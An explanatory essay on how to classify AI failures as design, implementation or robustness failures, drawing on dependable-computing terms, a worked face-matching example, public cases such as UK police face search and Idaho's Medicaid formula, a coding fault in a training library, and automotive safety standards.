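# Implementation, design and robustness failures in AI: how to classify a system that was badly tested

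## The question and the terms it depends on

Developers test an AI system before they release it, but some systems that pass still fail in use. Engineers, regulators and courts then have to classify the failure. It may be an engineering error, meaning that somebody planned, built or tested the system wrongly, or a lack of robustness, meaning that the system worked where its developers tried it but failed under the conditions it met later. Published schemes classify cases with the same facts differently. Much of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with when people are justified in trusting a computer system. Its specialists have argued over these words since 1980.

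In a made-up case, a company sells the police a model that compares a photograph of a suspect with a store of custody photographs and returns a name. The contract allows at most 3% of answers to be wrong. The company tests the model on 1,000 photographs, 950 of men and 50 of women, and gets 19 wrong answers on the men and 10 on the women. The overall error rate is 2.9%, so the model passes. The police then search for women as often as for men. The model is still wrong on 2% of the men and 20% of the women, so 11% of its answers are now wrong. Did the company build the model wrongly, or is the model not robust?

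A real case in Britain is roughly similar to the made-up one. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the country's measurement institute, tested the face-matching software in the Police National Database, which has offered face search since 2013 according to the official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* quotes the laboratory's finding that, at a looser setting of the software, false matches came up in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives rates of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. But Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces pressed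 successfully to use a system with a known bias, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The made-up case is therefore better for settling definitions, since the British one is not an example of a flaw that nobody had noticed.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a chain of causes that much later work on AI has borrowed. A fault causes an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. "Error" here means a wrong value that arises between the programmer's mistake and the wrong answer on the screen, though newcomers tend to confuse it with one or the other.

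In the face-matching case, the fault is a set of weights, numbers the model learned in training, that put the faces of different women too close together. The fault is present from the day training ends. Avizienis and colleagues would call it dormant while the model compares men, because it has no effect. It becomes active when an officer submits a photograph of a woman, an input they call the activation pattern. The model then computes a similarity score that is far too high for two strangers, and this score is the error. A failure occurs only if the score exceeds the threshold for reporting a match and the model returns the wrong name.

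Many errors never get that far. The system may overwrite the bad value, or a later component may catch it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies the chain to trained neural networks and includes a processing step after the model that can prevent, detect or compensate for its errors. In a face search, the threshold filters out some of these errors, which is one reason the British figures hold only for a particular threshold setting.

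The chain also continues beyond the software. Avizienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as an external fault for any system that depends on it. If the matching model returns a wrong name, its failure is an external fault for the investigation. The police may then arrest the wrong person, or an officer may compare the two photographs, see the error and stop.

For the question of labels, the most useful feature of their account is that it separates when a fault was created from what activates it. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault is inside or outside the system, deliberate or not, and malicious or not. One viewpoint is the phase of creation, which is either development or use. Development runs from the first idea to the decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests, and use is everything afterwards. They cover activation separately from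 the eight viewpoints, in their description of how a fault, once present, produces an error.

The face-matching fault therefore dates from development, and photographs of women activate it ten times in the company's test and far more often in police use. People who say "built wrongly" are referring to when the fault was created, while people who say "not robust" are referring to the input that activates it. Both descriptions are true, so the chain alone does not determine what to call the failure.

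Researchers often fail to distinguish a fault from the conditions that activate it. Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016), in *The landscape of software failure cause models*, reviewed 156 papers and found that a large share discussed only defects in source code, while models of what activates a fault were rare. They gave activation conditions a separate category. Even so, the two reviewers who independently sorted the papers initially disagreed on 73 of them. One might see a model of faults where the other saw a model of faults and activations. Terminology also differs between sources, as a standard software engineering glossary uses "error" for what Avizienis and colleagues call a "fault".

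### Plans, their execution and two kinds of check

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the chain to AI. On their account, a fault may be a mistake in design or implementation, and a failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the face-matching case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The statement, written or implied, of what the system should do and under which conditions | The contract allows at most 3 wrong answers in 100 searches |
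| Design | The plan for meeting the specification, including the choice of data, model and tests | The company decides to train on a photograph collection that it already owns, most of it showing men |
| Implementation | The carrying out of the plan | An engineer writes the script that loads the photographs, and a slip in it discards every tenth file |
| Verification | Checking that the system meets its specification | The company counts 29 wrong answers in 1,000 and compares that with the limit in the contract |
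| Validation | Checking that the system serves its real purpose | The police try the model on the kinds of people they actually search for |

The made-up case depends on the difference between verification and validation, which are easy to confuse. NIST, the US standards institute, takes its glossary definitions of both from the international quality standard ISO 9000. Verification confirms, on objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements, while *validation* confirms, on the same kind of evidence, that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. A company can verify a system using only the contract. Validating it requires knowing the user, the use and the setting, as NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing points out. The face-matching model passes verification at 2.9% but would fail any validation that used a fair sample of police searches.

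Usage is less settled than the glossary suggests. Software courses teach verification and validation as two questions, which the UC Irvine slides give as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The same slides quote a 1984 definition by the software engineer Barry Boehm in which validation means checking compliance with the software requirements, which is closer to what ISO calls verification. Avizienis and colleagues use "validation" for checking the specification itself. In August 2026 NIST was still asking the public how to define these terms for AI, in its call for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The ISO definitions suit this question best because they separate the contract from the purpose.

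Avizienis and colleagues define failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, and not against the document that describes that function. A system can therefore comply with its written specification and still fail its users, and the failure then exposes a specification fault. Here the contract set one limit for all searches and did not mention women. If the company replied that nothing failed because it delivered what the contract required, Avizienis and colleagues would disagree. Their definition requires somebody to judge what the function was, and they admit that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

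### Four sets of data and the error rate

A trained model learns its behaviour from examples, so a claim that it "works" means little unless we know which examples it works on. The training data are the examples the model learned from. The test data are the examples the developer used to measure its performance before release, here the 1,000 photographs. The intended conditions are the users, inputs and settings the system is meant for. The actual conditions are those in which it is used, here a stream of searches in which half the subjects are women.

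The training and test data are files that somebody can open, but nobody has a complete list of the intended or actual conditions, so people learn about them by sampling.

One measure applies to all four. The error rate of a model *f* on a set *S* is its average loss over that set:

$$R_S(f)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell\big(f(x),y\big)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* the right answer, *f(x)* the model's answer, and |*S*| the number of examples. The loss ℓ is the penalty for answering *f(x)* when the truth is *y*. In the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the error rate is then just the share of wrong answers: 29/1,000, or 0.029, on the company's test data. A police force that minds a false match more than a missed one could set a heavier penalty for it. For the intended and the actual conditions, the average runs over all the cases that would arise, each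 counted as often as it arises, and a sample can only estimate it. ("Error" has its everyday meaning in "error rate": it counts wrong answers, not wrong internal states.)

A gap is the difference between the error rates on two sets. What a gap means depends on the pair, supposing that the model does worse on the set named second:

- Training data and test data: the model has picked up peculiarities of the examples it learned from, and they do not carry over to new ones.
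- Test data and intended conditions: the test result does not hold for the cases the system is supposed to serve, usually because the test data were a poor sample of them.
- Intended conditions and actual conditions: people are using the system outside its purpose, or the world has changed since somebody wrote the purpose down.
- Training data and intended conditions: what the model learned is not enough for the job it is supposed to do, whatever the test showed.
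- Test data and actual conditions: the developer's figure was a bad forecast of performance in use. Users notice this gap first.
- Training data and actual conditions: performance has dropped somewhere between the laboratory and the street, and the number alone does not tell where.

Avizienis and colleagues use "coverage" to mean how well the situations considered in a system's analysis represent those it will meet in operation. They doubt that coverage can be checked precisely, because that would take far more knowledge of the technology and its intended use than engineers can generally achieve. For AI, NIST adds that an evaluation result can become outdated because the environment can change, and that a system that does well under evaluation may do worse once people and organisations interact with it differently.

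The gap that users notice splits exactly into two parts:

$$R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{test}}=(R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{intended}})+(R_{\text{intended}}-R_{\text{test}})$$

In the face-matching case, the left side is 11% minus 2.9%, or 8.1 percentage points. Suppose the company and the police both understood that the model would be used equally for men and women. The intended conditions then match the actual ones, with an error rate of 11%, so the whole 8.1-point gap lies between the test data and the intended conditions, and the test was a bad sample. Suppose instead that the contract restricted the model to searches for men. The error rate under the intended conditions is then 2%, which is 0.9 points lower than in the test. The gap between intended and actual conditions is 9 points, and subtracting the 0.9 gives the same 8.1. The model, the test and the searches are identical in both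 versions, and only the contract or an unwritten understanding differs.

### What hangs on the label

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, give a practical reason for classifying failures: it can make it simpler to choose a response. The British case offers several responses, each based on a different view of what went wrong. The Home Office bought a new algorithm, the natural remedy for a fault in the model, and described it as having no statistically significant bias. But Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police version dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had since updated the product several times, which shifts attention from the supplier to the customer. The police inspectorate looked at how the technology was used and found problems that a new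 algorithm does not address. It made 16 recommendations after finding inconsistent oversight and practice, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026), and in a Home Office survey published alongside its report, nearly two-thirds of users could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

Money also depends on the classification, even apart from product liability law's distinction between kinds of defect. In January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a face search wrongly matched him to a burglary suspect filmed 100 miles away. He spent ten hours in custody and is seeking damages from two police forces, as Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces* reports. The police deny that the arrest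 was unlawful. They say the software supplied intelligence and did not determine the arrest, so on their account a human decision came between the false match and the harm.

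## Design failures and implementation failures in systems that learn

Anyone who blames a false match on the software must then say whether its makers planned it badly or carried out a good plan badly. The classical test is to compare the product with its plan. The failure lies in the implementation if the product departs from the plan, and in the design if the product matches the plan and fails anyway.

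The test works well on ordinary code. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) uses a short program that computes factorials. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. The plan is to return 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise to multiply the input by the factorial of the number below it. If the programmer types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, the program returns 11 for an input of 4, which is an implementation failure. If the plan had specified addition, the same code and output would be a design failure, so nobody could tell from the code alone which kind of failure it was.

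Even the correct version of the program has a design limit and an implementation limit. Given −1, it keeps subtracting 1, never reaches 0 and crashes. The specification is for integers in general, but the plan, which the code follows exactly, does not cover negative numbers. Given 21, the plan is right but the code returns a wrong number, because the answer is too large for the 64 bits that C typically reserves for it.

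### What counts as the plan

In the made-up face-matching case, the fault is in the weights. An optimisation program, not a person, set them by adjusting them in small steps to lower the average loss on the training photographs. No document gives the correct value of any weight, so anyone comparing the product with the plan must first decide what the plan was.

One candidate is the objective, the quantity that training is supposed to minimise. Suppose that 95% of the training photographs show men. If *e* stands for the error rate on each group, training lowers

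$$R=0.95\,e_{\text{men}}+0.05\,e_{\text{women}}$$

A model that is wrong on 2% of men and 20% of women scores 0.029, slightly lower than the 0.030 scored by a model that is wrong on 3% of both. An optimiser that correctly minimises this score will therefore choose the first model, even though its error rate in police use is 11% and the second model's is only 3%. On this reading the failure is one of design, because training did what the objective required.

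Other candidates are the choice of data, the training procedure and the behaviour that the company wanted.

| What counts as the plan | Does the product match it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: the lowest average loss on the training photographs | Yes | Design failure |
| Choice of data: the collection the company already owns | Yes, the company used that collection | Design failure |
| Training procedure: the written recipe of code, settings and steps | Yes, unless a slip in the code changed a step | Design failure, or implementation failure if the slip caused the wrong answers |
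| Wanted behaviour: tell any two strangers apart | No | Implementation failure |

The last row makes every wrong answer an implementation failure, whatever the cause. It has some appeal because the customer cares about the wanted behaviour, but it confuses the design with the specification. Every failure falls short of what the system is for, so this shortfall cannot show which sort of failure occurred. It is more defensible to treat the objective, the choice of data and the training procedure together as the plan of a learned system, and the weights as the product. The drawback is that most failures of learned systems then count as design failures, and only cases in which people or code did not follow the plan count as implementation failures.

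Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, distinguish design flaws from implementation flaws without referring to a plan. They map errors of omission (not doing something that one should have done) to design flaws, and errors of commission (doing something that one should not have done) to implementation flaws. Having too few training records for some groups counts as an omission, so the face-matching model would have a design flaw. Their own example is Amazon's hiring tool, which rated women's CVs below men's. They suspect that it learned from the CVs of the company's best engineers, most of them men, and picked up verbs that men use more often.

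This rule is hard to apply because one can usually describe the same act as either an omission or a commission. For example, one could say that the face-matching company left women out or that it trained on a collection of men. Chanda and Banerjee also list using an inappropriate logic as a commission error, and therefore an implementation flaw, though choosing a system's logic is clearly a design decision. They concede that the categories are not airtight.

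### English tests and Medicaid limits

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies both labels to public cases, as part of a wider classification of AI failures. Its example of a design failure began in 2014, when the BBC programme *Panorama* found that international students in Britain were cheating on English tests by sending other people to sit them. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the tests, used voice recognition to look for the cheats. According to a National Audit Office report quoted in the paper, ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable", which left only 3% free of suspicion. The Home Office started to cancel the visas of people with an "invalid" test, although it lacked the expertise to validate the results and had not yet taken an expert opinion on the voice evidence.

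Experts for the National Union of Students and for the Home Office gave estimates of the method's error rate that ranged from 1% to 30%. If that rate means the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, 1% would be about 340 wrong results and 30% would be about 10,000. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of them won by disproving the allegation, so the appeals are little help in judging which estimate is closer.

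Raji and colleagues call this a design failure because nobody designed the system to prevent false accusations. Anyone who builds a classifier must decide how many innocent people it may flag in order to catch more of the guilty, and Raji and colleagues think the balance here was wrong. But they say they cannot be sure the voice model was trained to favour catching cheats, so for the model itself, the design label is an inference from the results. The published percentages could look the same if ETS had planned for very few false accusations and an engineer had set a threshold wrongly, and that would be an implementation failure. The case for the design label is much stronger for the visa procedure as a whole, because the plan is visible. The Home Office cancelled visas based on results that it could not check.

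Their example of an implementation failure comes from Idaho. In 2011 the state tried to build a formula to limit assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some of them reported sudden and drastic cuts. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state calculated the amounts, it was told that this was a trade secret. The state disclosed the formula only after a class action and a court order. Richard Eppink, the organisation's legal director, said that the state had based the formula on corrupt historical data, and that its developers had first had to discard two-thirds of the records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense. Eppink was the state's opponent in this dispute, so this is one side's description of the data.

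Raji and colleagues count the case as an implementation failure because, they argue, checking the data is a critical step in building such a system, and the team "chose to use a highly problematic dataset". This fits badly with their own definition of a design failure, which lists "how to process the training data" among the design choices, since choosing a dataset is also part of planning the system.

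The clerks who entered wrong figures years earlier did their job badly, but their job was not to build the formula. Throwing out the unusable records was sensible. That leaves the decision to fit the formula to the remaining third. Had the team lost two-thirds of its records at random, the rest might still have served, with margins of error about 1.7 times as wide, because statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of records. But data-entry errors are unlikely to be random. If people with complicated needs have longer files, and longer files contain more mistakes, the remaining third describes simpler cases, and the formula will be wrong for those who need the most help. It is not clear from Eppink's remarks whether this happened in Idaho.

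Choosing bad data is an implementation failure only if the plan called for good data and somebody failed to get or check it. An example would be a team that was supposed to validate its records but skipped the step and never noticed the errors. The Idaho developers did notice the errors, since they removed most of the file, and they chose to use the rest knowing about the problem. "Design failure" is the better label for that choice. The Idaho plan was also weak because the people who reviewed appeals thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the system's results, which Raji and colleagues use as an example of missing safety features.

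### A coding fault in a training library

Machine learning has clear implementation faults, and they are easiest to find where the plan is a formula. TRL is a Hugging Face software library for training language models with reinforcement learning and other methods. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training code makes the better answers more probable. The code can also add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. It computes this penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word).

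*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a formula for the penalty, and Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the library's documentation, repeats it:

$$D_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

Each π is the probability that one version of the model gives to token *t*, given the tokens before it. The current version is π<sub>θ</sub>, the version that wrote the answers is π<sub>old</sub>, and the reference model is π<sub>ref</sub>. The bracket is 0 where the current version and the reference agree, and it grows as they move apart. The ratio in front is there because the old version wrote the answers while the penalty is meant for the current one. To average over everything the old version might have written, one multiplies each term by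 π<sub>old</sub>, which cancels the denominator:

$$\sum \pi_\theta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)=1+\sum\pi_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1$$

The ones cancel, leaving the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They cancel only if each token has its own ratio.

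When the user chose the "sequence" option, the library instead replaced each token's ratio with an average over the whole answer, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), which cites pull request 6594 (a proposed code change) in the library's repository. Suppose an answer has two tokens, to which the old version gave probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the current version gives 0.4 and 0.2, and the reference model gives 0.8 and 0.1. The bracketed terms are 0.307 and 0.193, and the ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the average penalty should be 0.355. With one shared ratio, it is 0.313 if the code takes the arithmetic mean, as Bajaj writes, or 0.25 if it takes the geometric mean, which is how Hugging Face defines the ratio for a sequence. Bajaj also puts the reference model in the ratio's denominator where DeepSeek has the old version, so DeepSeek's formula is the safer guide to what the code should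 have done.

According to Bajaj, the training loss went on falling normally in affected runs. The account includes no curves or figures from such a run, but there are good reasons to expect this. An optimiser lowers whatever number the code computes, whether or not the formula is right. At the first update after the model has written its answers, the current and old versions of the model are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the right and wrong formulas give exactly the same loss. The weight updates still differ, because the right formula ties each penalty to the probability of its own token, while the wrong one spreads it over the answer. The losses later diverge, but only slightly. Hugging Face's example settings multiply the penalty by 0.001, so in the two-token case the gap between 0.355 and 0.25 changes the loss by about 0.0001.

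Bajaj says that a contributor found the fault by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification. Bajaj's summary also names an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect it, and a programmer could have worked out the two-token example by hand and turned it into an automatic test. Bajaj's conclusion that no measurement during training could have revealed the fault is therefore too strong. The fault could corrupt runs with the "sequence" option only where the penalty was switched on, so Bajaj's claim that it corrupted every run with that option is also too broad. Hugging Face's recipe for Group Sequence Policy Optimization, the best-known method of that type, sets the penalty to zero.

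This is an implementation fault because the code departed from the library's stated plan. Hugging Face's documentation gives the per-token formula for the penalty and makes no exception for the "sequence" option. DeepSeek's report uses one ratio per token throughout, while the sequence method uses one ratio per answer and no penalty. Neither describes the combination in which the fault appeared, so a programmer might have thought that the shared ratio belonged in both places. How much the fault harmed any trained model is unknown.

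### Can software malfunction at all?

Floridi and colleagues would trace the TRL fault to design. Their argument depends on the difference between a type, such as a model of camera, and its tokens, the individual cameras. Tokens in this sense are unrelated to the tokens of a language model.

1. An item "dysfunctions" if it does its job less reliably or less well than people may justifiably expect of items of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is an example.
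2. If all items of a type do the job badly, they behave as one can expect of that type, and the fault is in the design. A ballpoint pen that writes poorly on most paper is a bad design, and no single pen of that kind is defective.
3. An item can therefore fall short of its type only if something goes wrong after the design stage, in manufacture or through wear.
4. With software, choosing the algorithm and writing the code are both part of the design. Only the physical machine comes afterwards.
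5. Every intact copy of a program contains the same instructions, so no copy can do worse than the others unless the machine fails.

It follows that software cannot dysfunction, and that failures that do not come from hardware come from design. Floridi and colleagues allow for one other kind of malfunction, "misfunction", in which a product does its job but has a harmful side effect that a comparable product would avoid. They mention a film camera that took good pictures but overheated. A type of software can misfunction under narrow conditions, but they attribute that to poor design as well.

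One could object that an overheating camera fails at its job, because part of that job is not burning the user. They answer that a list of such harms to avoid would never end. Writing a complete specification for an AI system runs into the same problem.

The conclusion depends largely on the fourth premise. If writing code counts as design, then a mistyped plus sign is a design error by definition, and so is the averaged ratio in TRL. The distinction between a wrong plan and a slip in carrying it out then falls within the design stage, where somebody still has to find out whether the formula or the code was wrong. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, had already supplied a way to do that by classifying computing errors by the level at which they arise in design and implementation. They hold that malfunction, as philosophers of technology normally use the word, is only one type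 of miscomputation, so software that cannot malfunction in that sense can still go wrong in several ways.

The fifth premise is also less secure for trained models. All copies of one weights file are identical, so no copy of the face-matching model can be worse than another. But if a company trains twice from the same recipe, with different random starting weights, it usually gets two different models, and one may do worse on women. Floridi and colleagues accept that a type can be a token of some higher type. If the recipe is the type and each training run produces a token, a model can fall short of what people may expect from its recipe, much as a badly made starter motor does. Training then resembles manufacture, and a learned system can dysfunction without a hardware fault or an error in the plan.

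In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, a direct reply, de Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that the case against malfunction assumes that engineers have complete control over a machine's behaviour through their software, and that the software is self-contained. They reject the first assumption because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault. This is a good reason not to blame engineers for every fault, but a weaker reason to think the faults are not in the design, since a design can contain errors that nobody could have found.

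Their objection to self-containment is stronger. Many people and programs now take part in creating and running a piece of software, so its performance can vary even if the hardware works and nobody has made a design error. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes something close to this. Its developers used one set of programs to generate answers and another to train, and the two could send identical inputs through different parts of the same model. Hugging Face also warns that two such programs can give significantly different token probabilities from the same weights. A developer could call this poor design of the combined system, but then the design includes software that other people wrote for other purposes. de Haas (2025), in *Can't software malfunction?*, a short summary of the paper, concludes that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated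 it. The TRL fault is an exception in that what failed and why were clear, because there was a written formula to compare with the code.

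## Robustness failures and the conditions a system is meant for

A system is robust if its performance holds across a stated range of conditions, so nobody can check a claim of robustness that doesn't state the range. Judging robustness means comparing the system's performance under different conditions, rather than comparing its code with a formula.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, split the idea into four parts. The target is whatever ought to stay stable, such as an error rate. The modifier is whatever changes, the domain is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* over a domain *D*, with tolerance α, if

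$$d\big(T,\;T|_{do(M=m)}\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } m\in D$$

Here *d* measures how far the target moves, and *do(M = m)* means setting the modifier to *m*. It is enough that the target would stay stable if somebody made this change, even if nobody does.

For the face-matching model, take the error rate as the target and the share *w* of searches for women as the modifier. The model is wrong on 2% of men and 20% of women, so

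$$R(w)=0.02(1-w)+0.20w=0.02+0.18w$$

In the company's test, *w* was 0.05 and the error rate was 2.9%. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the model is robust as long as women make up no more than about 10.6% of searches. With a tolerance of 10 points, it is robust up to about 61%, which includes the way the police use it. Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether the model is robust because they accept different tolerances.

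The choice of target matters just as much. The model was wrong on 20% of women both in the test and in police use, so its performance on women was poor but stable. The model's overall performance got worse only because the mix of people changed. Stable performance can still be poor, so Freiesleben and Grote presuppose a model that already does well under its training conditions.

Official definitions can be much looser. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only international standard on AI robustness the EU had adopted describes it as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No face-matching model could do that, since some photographs are too dark to show a face. The EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but sets no metrics or thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues want developers to state what has to stay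 stable and against which changes, which depends on how the system is used. A filter that selects videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks many harmless videos, while a shop may accept false alarms from a system that catches most shoplifters.

*Machine Learning Testing* (2019) quotes an older, narrower definition from software engineering, under which a system is robust if it works correctly when it receives invalid inputs or operates in stressful conditions. A clear photograph of a woman is neither an invalid input nor a stressful condition, so by this definition the police did not have a robustness problem.

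*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* builds the range into the safety requirement. For every input *i* and model *M*,

$$A(i)\Rightarrow G\big(i,M(i)\big)$$

*A* is an assumption about the conditions and *G* is a guarantee about the output. The requirement applies only to inputs that satisfy *A*, for which the output must satisfy *G*. Nobody can prove that a realistic system meets this requirement for every input, so the practical version sets a minimum share of those inputs for which *G* must hold. Suppose the minimum is 97%. The face-matching model passes if *A* is "the photograph shows a man", because it is right on 98% of men. It fails if *A* is "the photograph shows a person" and half of the people are women, because it is then right only 89% of the time.

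If robustness is judged against the range of conditions a system is meant for, a developer can make almost any system count as robust by narrowing that range. The range is therefore useful only if someone set it before the failure and it matches the use the customer was paying for.

### Misuse, missing data and attacks

People say a system lacks robustness when it is used outside its intended conditions, when its training data left out some of those conditions, or when an adversary has altered its inputs. Any of these can also be a design failure.

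Misuse can take a system outside the conditions it is meant for. In *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a driver who switches on a motorway function in a town, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. ISO expects manufacturers to deal with misuse that they can reasonably foresee, but not with deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. This also seems a sensible test for whether to call a failure a design failure. Drivers will predictably try a motorway function elsewhere, and a car can often detect where it is, so a plan that ignores this misuse is wrong for the task.

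The world can also change after release. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a model that learned in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as a dry cough and loss of smell, which became less common with the variants of 2022. Its designers could have known that viruses mutate, even if not which symptoms would fade, so planning no checks after release would be a design failure. Sometimes the system itself changes the conditions, as when loan applicants learn what a credit model rewards and adjust their behaviour.

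Gaps in the training data are nearly always a matter of design, because the choice of data is part of the plan. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that matched certified ophthalmologists during training at grading eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. In a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs, because clinic staff had taken them in poor light. If the makers intended the model for ordinary clinics, ordinary clinic lighting was an intended condition and the plan should have provided for it. It would be an implementation failure if the plan had called for such photographs and a script had discarded them. There are also conditions so rare that nobody would have thought to list them. One can still say that the plan was incomplete, but this is no longer much of a criticism of the planners. (Tests may omit the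 same conditions as the training data, which is a separate flaw.)

Failures caused by attacks are harder to classify. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, recalls the well-known case of a small sticker on a stop sign that made AI models read it as a speed limit sign. Whether such a failure is also a design failure depends on whether resistance to attack belonged in the specification. Freiesleben and Grote consider this resistance essential for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist who estimates the spread of a virus. The car's specification would therefore be faulty if it did not mention attackers.

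### The road-vehicle standards

The car industry has had to turn these distinctions into rules, which it sets out in three documents. One of them, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls this standard "fault-oriented". Engineers applying it assume that the intended function is safe and look for faults that make the vehicle deviate from it.

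This leaves out a car that does something dangerous although every part works as built. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard with the motorway example, covers that case. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which takes two forms:

- An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, nobody included an uncommon road sign, and the system cannot process it.
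- A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor with too short a range.

Neither kind of insufficiency does any harm until a "triggering condition", a specific condition of the driving scenario, activates it and sets off the hazardous reaction. The scheme closely resembles the chain from dependable computing, with the insufficiency in place of the dormant fault and the triggering condition in place of the activation pattern. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because the measures against them are different. The division between the two standards is therefore based on remedies and does not prove that an insufficiency is not a fault.

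ISO also lists a lack of robustness to sensor variations or diverse environments as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour in a system free of ISO 26262 faults. A lack of robustness is then something to fix in the specification or the design, so classifying a failure this way does not rule out a design flaw. When ISO refers to performance insufficiencies "in the implementation", it means in the system as built. If engineers chose a sensor with too short a range and installed it correctly, the failure is still one of design.

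*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) observes that ISO 26262 did not adequately cover the functional insufficiencies of AI components, while ISO 21448 explicitly did. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. Manufacturers are to handle an AI system's malfunctions with tailored parts of ISO 26262. They are to handle functional insufficiencies with an extended version of ISO 21448 and a model of what causes them. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a program that optimises an engine.

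In practice, this leads investigators of machine-learning errors to examine the plan. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, write that the causes of an AI error may lie in the safety requirements, the datasets or the design of the model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a shift of focus from implementation to data and tooling. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page from the safety consultancy UL Solutions, gives the example of a kind of animal missing from the training data because the specification was insufficient. The triggering condition is the animal on the road. Many machine-learning researchers would call the same event a distribution shift and look for a more robust model.

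The scheme still includes implementation faults. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, and a fault like the averaged ratio in TRL would belong there.

ISO 21448 gives an example of a perception error that can be used to test the division. An automatic emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The standard attributes this to a performance insufficiency, such as inaccurate perception, that the circumstances around the sign triggered. But the same braking could have other causes.

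| Cause of the false braking | Where it belongs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A hardware fault corrupts the network's weights in memory | ISO 26262 | Hardware failure |
| A coding slip distorts the image before it reaches the network | ISO 26262 | Implementation failure |
| Everything works as built, but nobody specified training images of such signs | ISO 21448, as ISO/PAS 8800 extends it | Design failure, and a robustness failure if the makers intended the car for such roads |
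| The engineers chose a camera that cannot resolve the sign at that distance | ISO 21448 | Design failure |
| Somebody altered the sign to deceive the car | Probably ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity | Robustness failure, and a design failure if the specification should have covered attacks |

The coding slip falls under ISO 26262 because, as Skoglund and colleagues explain, that standard still covers conventional code that prepares a model's input, even when the code is part of an AI system. The last row is the least certain. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats but includes the effects of a vehicle's surroundings. If a teenager puts a band's sticker on a sign and the car misreads it, that looks like a triggering condition. If an attacker puts the same sticker there to cause a crash, it looks like a security matter, although the network receives identical pixels.

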